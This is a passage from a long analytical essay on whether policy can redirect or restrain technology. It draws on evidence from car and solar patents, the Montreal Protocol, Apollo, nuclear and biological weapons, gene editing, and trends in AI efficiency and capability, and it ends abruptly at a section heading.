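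Waiting to redirect research makes catching up take longer. Suppose all research goes into one technology at a time, improving it by 2% a year while the other stays the same. A clean technology that starts half as productive as the dirty one needs about 35 years of research to catch up. If the government waits ten years while the dirty technology improves, the clean one will then need about 45. This is a reason to act early even when people expect to understand the problem better later.

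The model also weakens the argument against countries acting alone. In a version with two regions, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer North may be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes.

### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested these ideas on the car industry. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To exclude minor inventions, they used only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. This left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005.

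Comparing fuel prices and patents over time would be unreliable, because a recession or a scientific breakthrough could affect both. Aghion and colleagues therefore estimated a separate fuel price for each company. General Motors sells more of its cars in the United States and Toyota sells more in Japan, so a rise in American fuel tax matters more to General Motors. If companies respond to fuel prices, General Motors should shift towards clean patents more than Toyota does. Events that affect every carmaker equally don't change the difference between them.

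One study found that companies facing higher fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, reports that the study's estimates of the elasticity of clean patents with respect to fuel prices ranged from 0.843 to 0.970. A 10% higher fuel price would therefore go with about 8% to 10% more clean patents. In an earlier study of American energy patents, the economist David Popp found a weaker response to energy prices, with a 10% rise leading to about 0.6% more patents at first and 3% more in the long run.

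Aghion and colleagues also found the path dependence the theory predicts. Companies that had patented a lot of clean technology tended to patent more of it, and companies with many engine patents tended to keep patenting engines. A company's inventors also did more clean work in countries where other companies were doing it. A fuel tax therefore has to overcome the influence of both a company's own past research and the research of companies around it.

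This is good evidence that prices influence what engineers try to invent, although it measures patents rather than the cars people drove. Some of the "dirty" patents made petrol engines more efficient, which can reduce pollution or let people drive more powerful cars. Manufacturers of American passenger cars used most of the large improvement in engines between 1980 and 2004 for power. Aghion and colleagues cite figures showing that the cars' fuel efficiency improved by only 6.5% over that period, while their horsepower rose by 80%.

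### Subsidising production

A government can also subsidise production instead of research, and rely on the experience curve to make the technology cheaper. Suppose a clean technology costs 200 a unit and its rival costs 100. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, the first four doublings reduce it to 160, 128, about 102 and about 82. Buyers need a subsidy until shortly after the third doubling. If the rival's cost meanwhile falls to 80, the government has to pay for longer.

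An experience curve alone can't prove that the government's subsidy cut the cost from 200 to 82, though the government will probably claim it did. The cost might have fallen over time anyway, or people might have bought more because the technology was getting cheaper. To judge the subsidy, researchers have to find out what made the technology cheaper.

### Solar modules

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that solar panels cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

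They started with an equation for the cost of a module, which combined the cost of silicon, other materials, and costs such as labour that depend on the size of the factory. They then estimated how much the change in each variable had contributed to the fall in cost. For example, modules converted 8% of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2% in 2012, so a manufacturer could get almost twice the power from the same amount of glass and silicon.

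| Change between 1980 and 2012 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 16% |
| Less silicon per module | 14% |
| Larger silicon wafers | 11% |
| Larger factories | 11% |
| Fewer faulty products | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −4% |

Kavlak and colleagues then traced these changes to the activities that produced them. They credited research and development with 59% of the fall in solar module costs, economies of scale with 22%, and learning from routine production with 7%. Workers getting better through practice therefore explains only a small part of the experience curve for solar modules.

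To estimate the effect of policy, they attributed all the economies of scale, all the learning and half of the research to policies that expanded the market. Germany, for instance, passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years. They included half of the research because private companies had funded roughly half of clean energy research. The total came to about 60%. Even if private research had achieved nothing, the share would be about a third.

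The 60% figure assumes that companies would not have built the larger factories or done the research without these policies, which the equation can't test. The assumption is plausible, since few people would have bought solar power for their homes at 1990s prices, but some customers, such as owners of remote telephone masts, would have bought modules anyway. Kavlak and colleagues also estimate that up to 23% of the fall came from developments in other industries, especially semiconductors, and solar subsidies did not cause those developments.

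Of the $27.99 total fall in cost, $24.99 came before 2001, so percentages for the whole period mostly describe the early years. The same method, applied to each period separately, attributes about 57% of the fall before 2001 and about 75% of the fall afterwards to policies that expanded the market. By 2012 a typical factory made a thousand times as much capacity each year as one in 1980.

By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents a watt, although many were losing money at that price. An equation also leaves out the individuals who helped bring prices down. Shi Zhengrong, who had trained in Australia, founded the manufacturer Suntech in China in 2001, just as German subsidies were creating a large export market. Solar power might have become cheap without him, but perhaps later or somewhere else.

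### Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. It required a 50% cut by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out. Some writers think the treaty succeeded because manufacturers already had substitutes. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested this by counting patents and scientific articles.

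She identified 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared them with other industrial chemicals that were hazardous air pollutants but had nothing to do with the ozone layer. If chemists were just publishing and patenting more overall, papers and patents on both groups should have grown at similar rates after 1987.

Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before the treaty, and the number was hardly growing. Dugoua estimates that the treaty increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison chemicals. A second method, which combines the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' history before 1987 as closely as possible, gave increases of 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but it is large by both methods.

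She also considered whether companies had already made the inventions and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. If they had, patents should have jumped straight after the signing, but they increased gradually, and the difference became statistically significant only in 1989. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because patents grew about as much for substitutes used in products consumers never saw.

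The best evidence that the treaty mattered is that companies had earlier abandoned research on substitutes for CFCs. Chemists had known of these kinds of molecules since the 1930s, and some manufacturers began to study them in the late 1970s. They stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of new regulation. The chemistry was the same in 1988, but the treaty had given companies much more reason to work on it.

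Two of the 14 molecules were already in production, but one was too toxic for many uses and the other would have required changes to refrigeration equipment. For the other 12, companies still had to find out how toxic they were, how to make them cheaply and how to adapt existing machines.

Dugoua thinks the treaty worked in stages. The first cuts were modest but binding, partly because the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. Companies responded by improving the substitutes, which made deeper cuts cheaper, and governments then agreed to them. Rival countries can therefore sometimes start with a limited agreement that makes a stricter one affordable.

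The treaty redirected invention very effectively, but governments later had to replace many of the substitutes. These were hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, one that became common in car air conditioning warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments amended the treaty again to reduce these gases too.

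### Apollo

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. By then, American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. Funding for NASA, the American space agency, peaked at more than 4% of federal spending in 1966. Two astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

Apollo is strong evidence that a government can make a capability arrive earlier. The Soviet Union was also trying to reach the Moon, but its rocket failed in all four test flights. Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972, so without Apollo the first landing might well have come decades later. The programme also changed the order of inventions. People walked on the Moon four years before anyone made a call on a handheld mobile phone, and it is easy to imagine the phone coming first by half a century.

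Critics say that Apollo had little lasting effect on the direction of technology, and they are right about travel to the Moon. The Saturn V rocket last flew in 1973, and NASA's share of federal spending fell to about 1% by 1975. The theory of directed technical change explains why the effect didn't last. Apollo greatly increased what engineers knew, but no other customer wanted a rocket that size, so they had no market for further work on it once the government stopped paying.

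The claim that policy changed what was invented is less convincing for electronics. By one common estimate, Apollo's guidance computer used about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963, when they were expensive and few companies trusted them. But the American missile programme was also buying chips, there were many other possible buyers, and manufacturers kept improving chips after Apollo ended. Chips would probably have become cheap without Apollo, though perhaps a few years later.

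### Did the substitute already exist?

A determinist can reply that policy succeeds in redirecting technology only where a near substitute already exists. On this view, governments changed refrigerants because other refrigerants were available, and the treaty did little more than speed up the switch. The cases support this only in part:

| Case | What existed beforehand | What changed afterwards |
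|---|---|---|
| Refrigerants | Known molecules, mostly untested and expensive | Companies made them safe and cheap enough to use |
| Solar power | Working cells, far too expensive for ordinary electricity | Modules became cheap enough to compete with coal |
| Cars | Electric cars, with heavy and expensive batteries | Companies did more research on clean cars where fuel cost more |
| Moon landing | Rockets that could put a person in space | Engineers built a way to reach the Moon, but no market followed |

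In every case engineers had something to start from, as we would expect if technology evolves in small steps, but a starting point need not be a near substitute. In 1980 solar modules cost $29 a watt, too much to be a substitute for a coal-fired power station. They became one over the following decades, probably in large part because of policy. If a determinist now says solar power was a near substitute all along, almost any technology that later succeeds would count as one too.

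In the late 1970s the United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays. Manufacturers could switch to pump sprays at almost no cost, and Dugoua found no sign that these bans encouraged work on the 14 molecules. When a good substitute is already available, companies can obey a rule without inventing anything. The later treaty led to more invention because companies did not yet have good replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners.

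These cases are better evidence that policy can replace one technology with another that does the same job than that it can get people to give up a capability. Refrigerators still keep food cold and cars still carry people. Governments influenced how these technologies worked and when the alternatives became affordable, but they did not persuade people to give up what the technologies did for them. A government that wants people to do without a capability can't expect inventors to help in the same way, by supplying a substitute.

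### Attempts that failed

Many attempts at redirection have failed, including some where a substitute existed. In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale, with a target equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. The chemistry worked, and Germany had flown aircraft on fuel made from coal during the Second World War. But oil prices fell and synthetic fuel could not compete. In 1985 Congress voted to close the corporation, with production far below the target.

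Governments also spent tens of billions of dollars on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more nuclear fuel than they use. They expected uranium to become scarce, but it stayed cheap, and the reactors were expensive and often unreliable. Germany finished building one at Kalkar but never started it.

In 1982, Japan's government tried to influence the design of computers by starting a ten-year project to build machines specialised for logical reasoning, which it hoped would lead to artificial intelligence. The researchers built working machines, but few people wanted specialised computers because cheap general-purpose ones, which had far more customers paying for their improvement, were getting better so quickly.

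Nobody has a complete list of attempts to redirect technology through policy, so we can't say what proportion succeed. Researchers are more likely to study successes such as solar power than forgotten subsidies. The failures suggest that governments often misjudge future prices, and that a technology needs to keep getting cheaper to survive without government support.

It can also take decades to tell whether an attempt has failed. In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of the new cars they sold there emission-free by 1998. Batteries weren't good enough, and in 1996 regulators dropped the early targets. General Motors later took back most of the electric cars it had leased to customers and crushed them. Meanwhile, companies had developed lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics, and these eventually made electric cars practical. California kept a version of its rule,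 and Tesla earned money in its early years by selling credits to carmakers that had not met their quotas. By 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. California's rule contributed to this growth, but in 2000 it would have looked like a clear failure to change what carmakers built.

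## Restraint: cases where a technology was delayed or given up

Getting people to go without a technology they want and could have is harder than offering them a replacement, and determinists doubt that such restraint can last.

### What counts as restraint

A technology can go unused without anyone deciding to give it up. AT&T dropped its video telephone because hardly anyone would pay for it. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon because its rocket kept failing. The Romans went without wheelbarrows, probably because nobody thought of them. These cases can't show whether people are able to turn down a technology they want.

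Restraint means holding back from a technology because it could harm others, despite having the ability and a strong incentive to pursue it. This is close to the definition in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would not have affected them directly. A temporary delay counts if someone chose it for this reason.

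Few cases meet the definition perfectly, because people usually have several motives. A government that cancels an expensive weapon may say it acted for the sake of peace, and historians have to work out how much the cost mattered.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

Jeffrey Heninger studied three possible cases of restraint for AI Impacts. One is a type of geoengineering in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. No country has tried it, although *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century.

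Opponents have held back geoengineering mostly by stopping research. Before 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on it, because many climate scientists considered the subject taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, published an essay that treated it as worth studying, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers planned two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. In one, a balloon would have released a few kilograms of particles over northern Sweden in 2021. According to AEI, an American think tank, opponents of that experiment included the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. Governments say they can't consider geoengineering without better evidence about the risks, and the experiments would have provided some.

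The trillions of dollars overstate the incentive, because no single country would receive them. AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country acting alone at around $10 billion a year, and that country would probably be blamed for any drought that followed. The restraint may be weakening. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments.

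Some countries, but not all, have given up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy had closed all four of its nuclear power stations by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided the same year to close its reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage, and about 1,100 early deaths from air pollution each year. The estimated benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion a year.

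The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a reactor was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts estimates that, under better rules, using nuclear power instead of coal for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year and about 20,000 lives.

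The estimate of lives saved looks too high. Parson's figure is 13,200 deaths from coal pollution in 2010, when coal supplied about 45% of American electricity. At that rate, replacing enough coal power to supply a fifth of the country's electricity would have saved about 5,900 lives a year. The financial saving also depends on comparing nuclear power with coal, since AI Impacts thinks nuclear would save little or no money compared with gas.

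Italy gave up nuclear power, a working technology, for decades. Its government is now planning to return to it, some 35 years after the last station closed (Martuscelli, 2025, *Giorgia Meloni's government bets on unproven nuclear tech*). This wasn't purely restraint for the sake of others, since voters who feared an accident were also protecting themselves. Italy also had coal and gas as substitutes.

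Heninger's remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a new vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for enough participants to catch the disease by chance. About 38,000 people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials, but researchers ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States around $1 trillion and 100,000 lives. Its second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines arrived, yields an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

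Others disagree about how much time the trials would have saved. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that estimated between one and eight months, whereas *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that they might not have been faster at all. AI Impacts' own figures give the sceptics some support. It says preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months and running it takes two, so researchers who started in January 2020 would have had results in November at the earliest, the same month Pfizer and Moderna announced theirs.

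### What stopped people

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can be very powerful, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk much more than a fine, because doctors might refuse to work with it again.

Restraint is also easier when the people who can block something gain nothing by approving it. Pfizer could have earned billions by finishing two months earlier, but the ethics boards that review medical research would have received none of that money. People blame a board much more for approving a harmful trial than for blocking a useful one, so boards are good at preventing harm but likely to block too much.

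Restraint can also sustain itself through the experience curve. People who can't use a technology don't learn to make it cheaper or safer, so it remains expensive and hard to trust. American power companies, for example, stopped ordering reactors and so lost the chance to get better at building them.

AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt these cases is that nobody knows how much of the value any particular company or government could have captured. If most of the gains would have gone to the general public, companies and governments had less temptation to resist than the total value suggests.

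### Maas's list of abandoned technologies

Maas describes many more candidates in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Maas has compiled a longer list of about 160 cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

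Many of his examples don't meet the strict definition of restraint. He says that people in England avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but petrol cars also had practical advantages, since they could travel much further and refuel in minutes. Teller's bomb would have been of little use to a country that could already destroy any city with a much smaller one.

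Even so, the list is useful because it shows how many different things can stop a technology, including treaties, public pressure and arguments between departments. Maas identifies three conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own:

- The technology needed a long period of development with an uncertain result, and developers had nothing profitable to sell along the way.
- A single institution controlled the work.
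- The public disliked the technology.

He thinks AI meets these conditions weakly or not at all. The profit condition also makes many of his cases less impressive, because people give up a technology more easily when they don't expect to earn much from it soon.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for people who think restraint is possible. They are far more destructive than any alternative, and the first country to build them used them in war within a month of its first test.

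Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found in *Almost nuclear* that 31 countries became able to make them between 1939 and 2012, but only 10 acquired them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, looked at governments' decisions instead. He counted 31 countries that at least explored the idea of a weapons programme, 17 that started one and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. Of the 21 countries that explored the idea but never got the bomb, 14 stopped before they had a programme, so giving up seems to be easier at that stage.

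Fuhrmann and Tkach's data contradict the claim in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *We are closer to nuclear war than at any time since 1962* (2026), that every country without nuclear weapons is technologically unable to make them. If that claim were true, none of these countries would be showing restraint. However, Fuhrmann and Tkach's measure is broad. It counts countries that have run plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, including small experimental ones, but a country also has to turn that material into a working bomb.

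Countries seldom held back from nuclear weapons mainly out of concern for others. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected it. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme. Some countries may get part of the benefit of a bomb without building one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the ability to make a bomb can give a country political influence, though it is a risky way to seek security. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries with this ability are targeted less often in military disputes.

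By the strict definition, most of these countries weren't showing restraint. They are still good evidence about steering, because other governments deliberately gave them reasons not to build weapons by negotiating a treaty in 1968, sending inspectors, restricting exports and threatening sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that the fear that nuclear power would spread the bomb led governments to adopt policies that helped prevent that spread. It calls this a "self-defeating prophecy". MacKenzie found the opposite in missile guidance, where people's expectations helped bring about what they expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970. There were five, or six including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb.

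Today's nine nuclear powers form 36 pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war with each other. If all 31 countries capable of building the bomb had done so, there would be 465 such pairs, though most of them would have no reason to fight.

Determinists can fairly reply that restraint only limited how many countries have the bomb, and did not prevent its invention or eliminate it. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, estimates that the United States and Russia held almost 86% of all nuclear warheads in January 2026, and says other countries' arsenals are growing. South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

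### Losing the skill to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the bomb could be uninvented, contrary to what people often say. Their reasoning was that weapons designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a country that wanted the bomb later would have to go through something like the original invention again.

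They summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original bomb.

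These comparisons are suggestive, but tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had devastated. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other requirements, including nuclear material, processing plants and somewhere to test the bomb.

A later American case shows that engineers can lose a skill and then recover it. In the 2000s the United States wanted to refurbish an old warhead but could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material inside it. The original factory had closed, its staff had kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had left. Engineers managed to make Fogbank again after years of work and tens of millions of dollars.

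So losing the skill would delay a new bomb rather than rule it out, and the delay might be short if a country accepted a crude design. It would still give inspectors more time to notice and other governments more time to respond. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that countries can make disarmament harder to reverse by also dismantling the institutions and supply networks around the weapons.

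### Biological weapons

In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. A treaty that bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons took effect in 1975. Almost every country has joined it, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

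The two-country game would predict this, because a country that can hide a violation in an ordinary-looking laboratory has little reason to fear the penalty. The United States also gave up fairly little by holding back. It already had nuclear weapons, and its officials doubted that germs, which act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, would be much use in battle.

Yet the norm against biological weapons survived the Soviet Union's huge violation of it. The Soviet government kept its programme secret partly because admitting to it would have been so damaging. No government today boasts of having biological weapons, though several boast of their nuclear weapons. As far as historians know, no country has used biological weapons on a large scale in war since Japan used them in China during the Second World War. The treaty seems to have strongly influenced what countries are willing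 to do openly, but it couldn't stop a determined government from building the weapons in secret.

### Scientists who held back

In the early 1970s biologists learned how to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

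In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments. Scientists appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments. For some experiments, researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Regulators later relaxed many of the rules as the danger came to seem smaller than feared, and by 1982 companies were selling insulin made by engineered bacteria.

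This case fits the definition of restraint better than most. The scientists knew how to do the experiments, could expect to become famous for them, and held back mainly to protect other people. But they gave up very little, since the pause lasted only about seven months and they expected to resume. They influenced the timing and design of the technology without trying to prevent it. Restraint was also easier because few laboratories could do the work, and many of them relied on the same government funders.

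The restraint on human germline editing has lasted longer. When scientists edit an embryo's genes, the future child can pass the changes on to their own children. In 2015, three years after researchers developed a cheap and accurate editing tool called CRISPR, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use it in this way until doing so was safe and had broad public support. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

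A single scientist with modest resources broke the norm, but no one else has announced the birth of an edited child. Restraint is easier here because parents can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having doctors test embryos and select a healthy one. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

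### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japan is a common older example. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country then largely abandoned them under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), partly because samurai preferred swords. Maas includes a 250-year ban on firearms in his list.

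Historians have strongly criticised this account. The shoguns restricted who could make and own guns but didn't ban them, and regional lords kept guns in their armouries. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in farming villages, where people used them to drive animals away from crops. Japan also had no major wars between 1638 and the mid-nineteenth century, so its rulers had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan quickly began to rearm.

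Japan controlled guns during a long peace, when it did not badly need them. This fits Dafoe's theory that countries have more freedom over technology when military competition is weak.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Advantage from going ahead | Substitutes | How easily others could spot a violation | Who could do it | Length of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large for the world, modest for one country | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Easily | Large countries | Decades so far |
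| Nuclear power in Italy | Moderate | Coal, gas and imports | Very easily | One government and its power companies | More than 35 years |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Large for the public, moderate for companies | Ordinary trials | Easily | A few companies and research centres | About a year |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's protection, in part | Fairly easily | About 31 countries | Decades for most of them |
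| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear and conventional weapons | With great difficulty | Many countries | Since 1969 for the US; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Recombinant DNA | Large for science, later for industry | Few | With difficulty until scientists published | A small number of laboratories | About seven months |
| Germline editing | Small so far | Embryo testing | With difficulty until a birth | Many laboratories | Since 2015, with one known breach |

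These seven cases are not a random sample, and they are too few to show which conditions matter most. But they are enough to refute the idea that people always adopt a valuable technology once they can. Restraint also doesn't seem to require that only a few countries or laboratories have the technology, since many could edit embryos.

The cases don't refute the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues about technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. In the table, only nuclear weapons clearly fit this description. Several countries built them, though most countries that could have did not.

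### The cases that historians miss

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because rejected technologies get little attention. People can also assume that a rejected technology would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it had.

This is probably right, but it doesn't show how much restraint there has been. Researchers who collect cases of restraint are selecting them too, and a list of 160 means little unless we know how many technologies people could have given up. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists candidates that the group hasn't investigated, such as airships and human genetic engineering. Some of these may turn out to reflect high cost or weak demand rather than restraint.

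People also tend to count a long delay as a failure once it ends. Suppose countries hold back 100 technologies, and restraint on each one has a 2% chance of breaking down each year. Restraint would last 50 years on average. But a historian looking back after 50 years would find that it had failed for about 64 of them, and after 100 years for about 87. The historian might conclude that restraint hardly ever works, even though it had typically lasted for decades.

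### What a delay is worth

For many people, a delay of 40 years would cover most of the rest of their lives. It can also reduce the total risk. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year that people use it:

| What people do | Chance of a catastrophe within 80 years |
|---|---|
| Start using it now | 55% |
| Wait 30 years | 39% |
| Wait 30 years and learn how to halve the yearly risk | 22% |

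Waiting can also do harm. If the estimate for Germany is right and the yearly rate stayed the same, closing half its reactors would cause about 11,000 early deaths over ten years. A delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm while it lasts than it causes, or if people use the time to make the technology much safer.

People who delay a technology don't always use the time well. The pause on recombinant DNA lasted only months, but scientists spent that time agreeing on safety rules. Opponents of geoengineering have delayed it for much longer, partly by blocking the experiments that could show how dangerous it is.

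## How far AI development fits the argument

Most of the evidence so far comes from older technologies. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is easier to measure because developers test each new model on many of the same problems. Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks.

### Where the progress comes from

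A developer can improve a model by training it with more computing power, by finding better algorithms or by using better data. Researchers often express the last two as savings in computing power. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, its efficiency gain is 3, and:

effective computing power = computing power used × efficiency gain

An earlier study, co-written by two of the Mechanize founders, estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing power developers used grew about ten million-fold over roughly the same period. If we count every doubling equally, computing power contributed about 62% of the combined growth and efficiency about 38%.

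In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the efficiency gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones. They started with a small transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all language models now use. They removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Their effects also overlapped, so together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network, rather than the 21.7 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

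They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to a typical large budget of 2023 gives these estimates:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, counting each doubling equally |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
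| Other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All of these together | About 3,400 | 100% |

If this is right, most of the measured progress in algorithms came from two changes. The transformer became so valuable because developers kept using more computation, about four times as much each year for notable models. One invention can therefore look like years of steady algorithmic progress.

The figures are uncertain, though. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used about a hundred thousand times less computation than the models of 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that extrapolating the same comparison to a budget about eight times larger gives a total gain of over 20,000. The larger budget alone can't explain such a big difference, so the result depends heavily on how researchers extend the trend.

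Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on data, which may matter more than algorithms. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) by training small models on different combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

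These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's comparison starts after the transformer was introduced. Both studies suggest that later changes to the transformer added fairly little efficiency. But small models probably benefit most from carefully chosen data, and some changes that save no computation are still needed to keep very large training runs from failing.

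The premise that technology evolves in small steps fits AI only in part. Developers improve their datasets and methods by trial and error, as paper mills improved their machines, but a few big changes and a huge increase in spending also drove progress.

### How smooth the progress is

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the earliest data are very uncertain. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

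Progress on this index has been fairly gradual, though the pace changed when developers found a new way to improve their models. However, an index that combines many tests will hide a jump on any one of them. A model that suddenly learned to find security flaws in software might gain only a few points overall, but the new ability could matter a great deal to anyone who runs a power station.

Smooth progress also doesn't prove that many independent people produced it. If a handful of companies each buy several times more computing power every year, progress can look like a natural trend even though it depends on a few decisions by their leaders.

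### Similar models from different companies

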